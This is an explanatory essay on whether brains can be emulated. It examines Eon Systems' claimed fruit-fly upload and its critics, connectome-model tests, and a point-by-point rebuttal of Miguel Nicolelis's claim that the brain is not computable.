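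This is encouraging when researchers can record from the animal first, but it helps much less with a preserved brain, which has no activity left to record. The teacher networks were artificial, two of them built from fly connectomes, so the test did not include unknown signals of the kind Randi and colleagues found in the worm.

Training a simulated network on a task can sometimes take the place of recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network from the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron and adjusted 734 unknown parameters until it could detect motion. The network's activity then matched recordings from real flies in dozens of experiments. The method depends on knowing what a circuit is for, which is easier for motion detection than for most of a human brain.

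### The claim to have uploaded a fruit fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and called it "a real uploaded animal".

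Two days later Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it worked. The company had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body, in a loop with four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as touching sugar or gathering dust, activate the corresponding sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 ms.
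3. Software reads a few chosen output neurons and turns their activity into commands.
4. The body acts on the commands for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the chosen outputs are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two of them steer, one sets forward speed, and others start grooming. Another output, MN9, triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon decided by hand how strongly each chosen neuron should affect the body. The leg movements came from controllers that had learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon also used the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but described its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it barely affected what the simulated fly did. The brain model has no plasticity, and Andregg acknowledged that the simulated fly could not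 form long-term memories.

The 91% comes from the 2024 paper, in which Shiu and colleagues found that 91% of 164 predictions were consistent with experiments. They tested feeding and grooming circuits in a brain model without a body, so the figure does not measure how accurately Eon's fly behaves. Most of the predictions came from a single experiment, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model was right about 101 of them, or 95%, which is probably the source of the "95% accuracy" in the version of Eon's announcement in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*.

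Only 14 of the 106 types lifted the proboscis, however, so a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87%. That model would have missed all 14, whereas Shiu's model correctly predicted 10 of them, with one false positive. On the predictions outside this experiment, it was right 84% of the time.

Critics objected mainly that the simulated body produced most of the behaviour. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn commands into coordinated steps, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script with rules such as "if dust, groom" could have replaced the connectome and produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in walking can turn even random signals into what looks like behaviour. The foundation, which promotes research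 on brain emulation, wants researchers to check whether neural activity in the model matches that in a living fly, for example in the ring of neurons that serves as the fly's compass.

Hayworth also objected, calling the video misleading in a post on X. He estimated that a true upload of a fly was years to decades away and that human uploading was many decades away, perhaps centuries. His timeline is now fairly close to the skeptics', though he still expects uploading to work.

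Andregg's defence was that uploading comes in "different levels". Preserving Hope replied that, by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, as is any brain model that uses anatomical wiring. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Those terms are fairer, because the brain model does not even meet the conditions for a minimal brain emulation in the 2025 review that Shiu co-wrote. The conditions include a diversity of cell types, but his model gives every neuron the same electrical properties.

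### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's walking may reveal little about the brain model behind it. In *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), they attached a simulation of the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly. Signals from the fly's body went into the worm network, and a second, artificial network converted the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. They trained the second network by deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewarded it for moving like a real fly. The resulting model walked very realistically, but the researchers called it "biologically meaningless".

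The sphinx's method differs somewhat from Eon's. The Transmitter reported that Eon had also used deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's own account describes hand-set connections and controllers trained by imitation. The warning applies to both, because a component trained on real fly movement could produce realistic behavior even if the brain model contributed almost nothing.

Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm connectome, but they did not test one. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* for the journal *eLife* asked them to try random networks, shuffled connectomes and other simple systems. Two reviewers also doubted that the worm's wiring was irrelevant. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too, so the trained network may have used a real worm rhythm. One of the two asked how the team could have recognised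 a useless model if they had not already known that the brain belonged to the wrong animal.

A later experiment makes the guess about random networks more plausible. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, left worm connectomes unchanged and trained only a small layer that read their output. On a set of standard tasks, randomised networks of the same size often did better than the real wiring. The results varied a lot with the set-up, and evolution did not shape the worm for those tasks. Still, a trained layer can evidently get useful output from a randomly wired network, so Shiu's shuffling test is more convincing than a video of a walking fly.

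### A connectome with a nerve cord, and flies that play games

The male fly connectome of September 2026 includes the nerve cord, one of the parts missing from Eon's fly. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* says the brain and nerve cord came from a single animal, and *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a press release carried by WebWire, gives the number of neurons as 166,700. Modellers can now follow signals from the brain into the circuits that control the legs, but they still have to estimate the electrical properties of the neurons and synapses.

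Within days, people were posting videos of the connectome playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Mineault examined the demos whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demo said that it had overlearned one song, could not play others and made little use of what the fly saw. Other programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or had trained the connectome's own weights. Amateurs can now download a fly's wiring and run it in a program. Mineault thinks that some real science may come of this, but that getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into action is still a research problem.

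## Miguel Nicolelis's claim that the brain cannot be computed

Kenneth Miller accepts that emulation is possible in principle, but Miguel Nicolelis does not. Nicolelis, a Brazilian neuroscientist long based at Duke University, pioneered brain-machine interfaces, which turn recorded neural activity into commands for a device. At a scientific meeting in Boston in February 2013, he said that "the brain is not computable and no engineering can reproduce it" and added that "downloads will never happen", according to *A leading neuroscientist says Kurzweil's Singularity isn't going to happen* (2013), a repost of an *MIT Technology Review* report.

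Nicolelis was arguing against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that people will copy their thoughts and memories into computers. Kurzweil had written that a brain with billions of cells and trillions of connections may still work by a fairly simple method. Nicolelis's objection was more about how the cells interact than how many there are. He said that the brain's most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among cells (their effects are not proportional to their causes), and he compared the brain to the stock market, which nobody can predict "because you can't compute it".

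### The argument of *The Relativistic Brain*

In their 2015 book, *The Relativistic Brain*, Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel made the full case that no Turing machine could simulate the brain. A Turing machine is an idealised computer, described by Alan Turing in 1936, that can carry out any step-by-step procedure given enough time and memory. In a favourable review of the book, Pacífico and Dantas (2023) call Cicurel a founder of Markram's Blue Brain Project, which is on the opposing side of the debate.

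*Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), a blog post, summarises much of the book, and Nicolelis explained other parts to Kathleen Miles of The WorldPost in 2015. Besides the unpredictable interactions, the argument has four parts:

- **Fields.** Spikes are roughly digital, but the brain's white matter, the bundles of long fibres that connect its regions, acts as a set of "biological coils". Their electromagnetic fields combine across the brain and act back on the neurons. Together they form an analog computer, which works with continuously varying quantities instead of digits.
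- **Self-modification.** The brain keeps rewriting its own structure, so it has no software that anyone could separate from the tissue and copy.
- **Organism, not mechanism.** Evolution produced the brain through a series of accidents that could never happen again. Nicolelis says that nobody can reverse engineer a thing that nobody built.
- **Gödel and Turing.** Computers handle only the kind of information that engineers count in bits. Brains also handle "Gödelian" information, which carries meaning, and so they are "hypercomputers", able to do what no Turing machine can.

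Nicolelis has hardly changed his conclusion since. He repeated it in a 2018 book chapter, *The human brain, the true creator of everything, cannot be simulated*. The publisher of *The True Creator of Everything* (2020) says his theory treats the brain as an "organic computer", but he said in Terra's *Nem inteligente, nem artificial* (2026) that the brain is not a computer, never was and never will be, presumably meaning a digital one. In Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), he called the hope of reproducing the brain in digital systems a great illusion that has lasted 80 years. His emphasis has shifted, however, and in Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026), an interview that previewed his next book, he spoke mainly about the political and economic power of AI companies.

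### Intractable, unpredictable and non-computable

Nicolelis moves between three claims that have very different consequences for emulation:

| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intractable | A procedure exists but would take too much time or memory | Solving chess by checking every possible game |
| Unpredictable | Tiny errors about the starting state grow until forecasts fail | The weather a month ahead |
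| Non-computable | No procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs | Deciding whether any given program will ever stop |

Only the last would make emulation impossible in principle, and the stock market is not an example of it. Traders fail to predict prices because they lack information about millions of people, and no one has proved that an algorithm couldn't predict them.

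Nicolelis also told Miles that non-computable functions are "things that cannot be solved analytically", which is a mistake. Solving an equation analytically means finding a formula that gives the answer directly. No such general formula exists for the motion of three bodies that attract one another by gravity, yet a computer can work out their paths in small steps. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, points out that NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away despite this difficulty. Simon was answering Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue, much as Nicolelis does, that brains are too complex for any computer to model.

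Whether the brain can be computed does not depend much on whether it is a computer. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette gives the example of a box of gas with a heater and a pressure sensor. The pressure follows from the temperature by physical law, without any algorithm, so the box is not a computer. But a computer can easily calculate the pressure.

### Chaos and the path a brain might have taken

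Even a one-line rule can be both computable and unpredictable. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and keep replacing it:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and so on. A computer can calculate any later term to any precision by carrying enough digits. But an error in the starting value doubles, on average, at each step, so an error of one part in ten billion grows about 8.6 billion times in 33 steps, making the forecast worthless. This also weakens Kurzweil's reply, because a simple method can still produce behaviour that nobody can predict.

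Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation do something the original might have done, so it does not need to make that forecast. Long-run behaviour can match even when the exact paths differ. Two runs of the rule from slightly different starting values soon differ in almost every term, but in both, typically about 20% of the terms are below 0.1. Simon similarly distinguishes emulating a type of brain from emulating one brain's exact course, and argues that chaos does not prevent the first. Uploading falls between the two, since it would need to reproduce one individual's memories and habits but not the same random fluctuations.

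A writer in Scientific American doubted that software, which is deterministic, could capture the "truly unpredictable mistakes" found throughout biology. But programmers routinely add random numbers to simulations, and can take these numbers from a physical source if ones generated by a formula seem too orderly. The simulated random events only have to match the brain's in frequency and size.

Errors in the rule itself are more serious. If someone measures the 4 as 3.83, the sequence usually settles into a cycle of three repeating values instead of varying chaotically. A brain model with slightly wrong synaptic strengths might likewise behave in a way the original brain never would. But this is a measurement problem, like the ones Miller raised, and better measurements could solve it.

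### Evolution and a brain that rewrites itself

A program can change its own settings as it runs, so a system that modifies itself can still be computed. In the two-line model of synaptic depression described earlier, for example, each spike changes how the synapse responds to the next. Slower changes need more equations and more data, but nobody has shown that they need anything else. If the brain has no separate software, the modeller has to copy the relevant properties of the tissue, which is what whole brain emulation aims to do.

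The argument from evolution confuses the brain's history with its present structure. An emulation copies a brain that already exists, so it doesn't matter that evolution probably would not produce humans if it ran again. Researchers have also reverse engineered evolved things, though ones far simpler than a brain. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how a squid's nerve fibre produces a spike. They calculated that the spike should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

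Some neuroscientists who map brains are much more hopeful than Nicolelis. Miles reported that in 2015 Winfried Denk, who invented one of the mapping techniques, thought a method for digitally replicating a person's mind might exist in about 40 years.

### How much precision an analog brain can use

Gary Marcus pointed out in The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* that most early computers were analog and that nobody knows whether the brain is analog, digital or a mixture. The computer scientist Valdemar Setzer (2023) says in *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis*, a commentary on a *Folha de São Paulo* interview with Nicolelis, that analog computers disappeared because digital computers could simulate them with far greater precision.

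An analog signal could defeat a digital computer only if its infinitely fine detail mattered, and noise prevents that. The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the most information that a signal can carry in the presence of random (Gaussian) noise:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the signal's bandwidth, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. With a bandwidth of 1 kHz and an S/N of 100, C is about 6,700 bits per second, or 2,000 measurements a second of about 3.3 bits each. Recording the signal more finely would mostly record noise.

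Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that an idealised neural network with infinitely precise connection strengths could compute functions that no Turing machine can. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even a tiny amount of noise removes this advantage, leaving the network able to do no more than a machine with a finite number of states. Their result covers networks of spiking neurons.

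None of this establishes how many signals an emulation must track. Tracking one such signal for each of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would produce about 70 terabytes of data a second, and tracking one for each of Miller's 170 trillion synapses would produce about 140,000 terabytes a second. The theorem also doesn't determine how much computation is needed to work out what each signal does next. An analog brain might therefore be impractical to emulate, but intractability is a weaker claim than Nicolelis's claim that the brain cannot be computed.

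### Electric fields between neurons

Nicolelis is right that neurons can influence one another without synapses. When neurons are active, currents flow through the fluid around them and create weak electric fields. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues, including Henry Markram, applied such fields to neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage inside a cell by less than half a millivolt, but that was enough to shift the timing of its spikes, especially when the fields varied slowly.

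In a 2019 experiment, Chia-Chu Chiang, Dominique Durand and colleagues watched a slow wave of activity travel along a slice of mouse hippocampus, then cut the slice in two and pushed the pieces back together. The wave crossed the cut, where no synapse could carry it, but it stopped when they left a wider gap. Both experiments used slices, so they do not show how much electric fields matter in a behaving animal. Still, a model that includes only synapses may leave out something important.

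Modellers can add the fields. At the frequencies of brain activity, the tissue behaves roughly like a simple electrical conductor, and the voltage at any point is approximately a sum over all the nearby currents:

V = Σ I / (4πσr)

Here I is the current at each source, r is its distance and σ is the conductivity of the tissue, which physiologists have measured. Chiang and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a computer simulation. In a whole brain the sum would have an enormous number of terms, but physicists already use shortcuts for similar sums, such as the gravitational forces among millions of stars. Electron microscopy helps here because it records the shapes and positions of neurons very well.

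The magnetic part of the theory has much less support. Nicolelis gave one chapter of the 2020 book the subtitle "It All Comes Down to One Picotesla of Magnetic Power". A picotesla is a trillionth of a tesla, and the Earth's magnetic field is about 50 million times as strong. A slight turn of the head changes the field through the brain by far more than a picotesla, with no obvious effect on thought.

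### Gödel, Turing and intuition

Nicolelis told Miles that Kurt Gödel had shown that mathematicians need intuition, which a computer will never produce. Gödel proved something narrower in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms F that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, there is a true statement G that F cannot prove. G in effect says "F cannot prove this statement". The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose concluded that because mathematicians can see that G is true, mathematicians are not machines.

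The standard reply is that mathematicians can see that G is true only if they know F is consistent. They have shown only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. Axioms that captured everything a human mathematician could prove would be immensely complicated, and nobody could simply see that they were consistent. Simon calls the premise that humans can always recognise the truth of G "problematic".

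Penrose gave his best answer in 1994. Suppose a mathematician learns that the formal system F captures all of their reasoning. Because they trust that reasoning, they conclude that F is sound. They can then see that the Gödel statement for F plus the assumption "I am F" is true. But that enlarged system cannot prove the statement, although it was supposed to capture everything the mathematician could work out. Penrose inferred that the mathematician was never F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from the mathematician's certainty of being sound, and that it arises whether or not the mathematician is a machine. The argument therefore doesn't apply to people who make mistakes, or who cannot be sure that they don't. Turing said in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and an emulation would make mistakes too.

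In the *Folha* interview, Nicolelis cited Turing in support of his claim. He said Turing knew his machine would get stuck on some problems and would then have to consult an oracle, and that "the oracle is a human being". Setzer, who has studied Turing's life, did not recognise the remark. Turing introduced an oracle in a 1939 paper as a mathematical device for comparing unsolvable problems, and wrote that it could not be a machine. He did not say it was a person, though he discussed mathematicians' intuition in the same paper.

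Nicolelis applied the argument to AI as well, telling Miles that text written by a computer would have no metaphors or irony. Language models now produce both, and by late 2026 AI had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, the field from which he took his example of intuition. These results count against his predictions about computers but are weak evidence about emulating brains, since AI models are not built like brains. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all".

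### A process that no algorithm could approximate

To prove Nicolelis right, researchers would have to find a physical process in neurons that no algorithm can approximate to within the brain's own noise, and show that behaviour depends on it. He proposes the brain's electromagnetic fields, but engineers routinely use computers to solve the equations that those fields obey, and he gave Miles and *Folha* no reason to think that the brain's fields are an exception.

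Danaylov (2015) reports in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* that the two men offered 23 predictions that others could use to falsify their theory. They predicted, for example, that the white-matter coils stop working in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and that more complex brains have more white matter. Both predictions could be true of a brain that a computer could emulate, so confirming them would not show that the brain cannot be computed.

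Mathematics provides better support for the claim. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts in a computable state and obeys an ordinary wave equation, but later reaches a value that no algorithm can compute. Some smooth physical laws therefore have non-computable solutions. But their example depends on infinitely fine detail in the starting wave, and noise would blur that detail in a brain. Penrose names a non-computable process, a quantum effect inside neurons, but it requires a new theory of physics, because computers can in principle calculate the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics.

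Recordings of neural activity alone could never prove Nicolelis's claim, because some program can reproduce any finite set of recordings, even if only by listing them. To prove it, he would need a well-tested physical law with non-computable consequences that survive noise, and evidence that neurons use it.

Setzer agrees with Nicolelis that much of the mind is not computable, but he does not look for such a process, because he thinks the brain does not produce thought at all. In his view, thinking, feeling and willing cause what happens in the brain. Nicolelis cannot use that argument, since in his own theory the mind is a product of the brain's physical activity.
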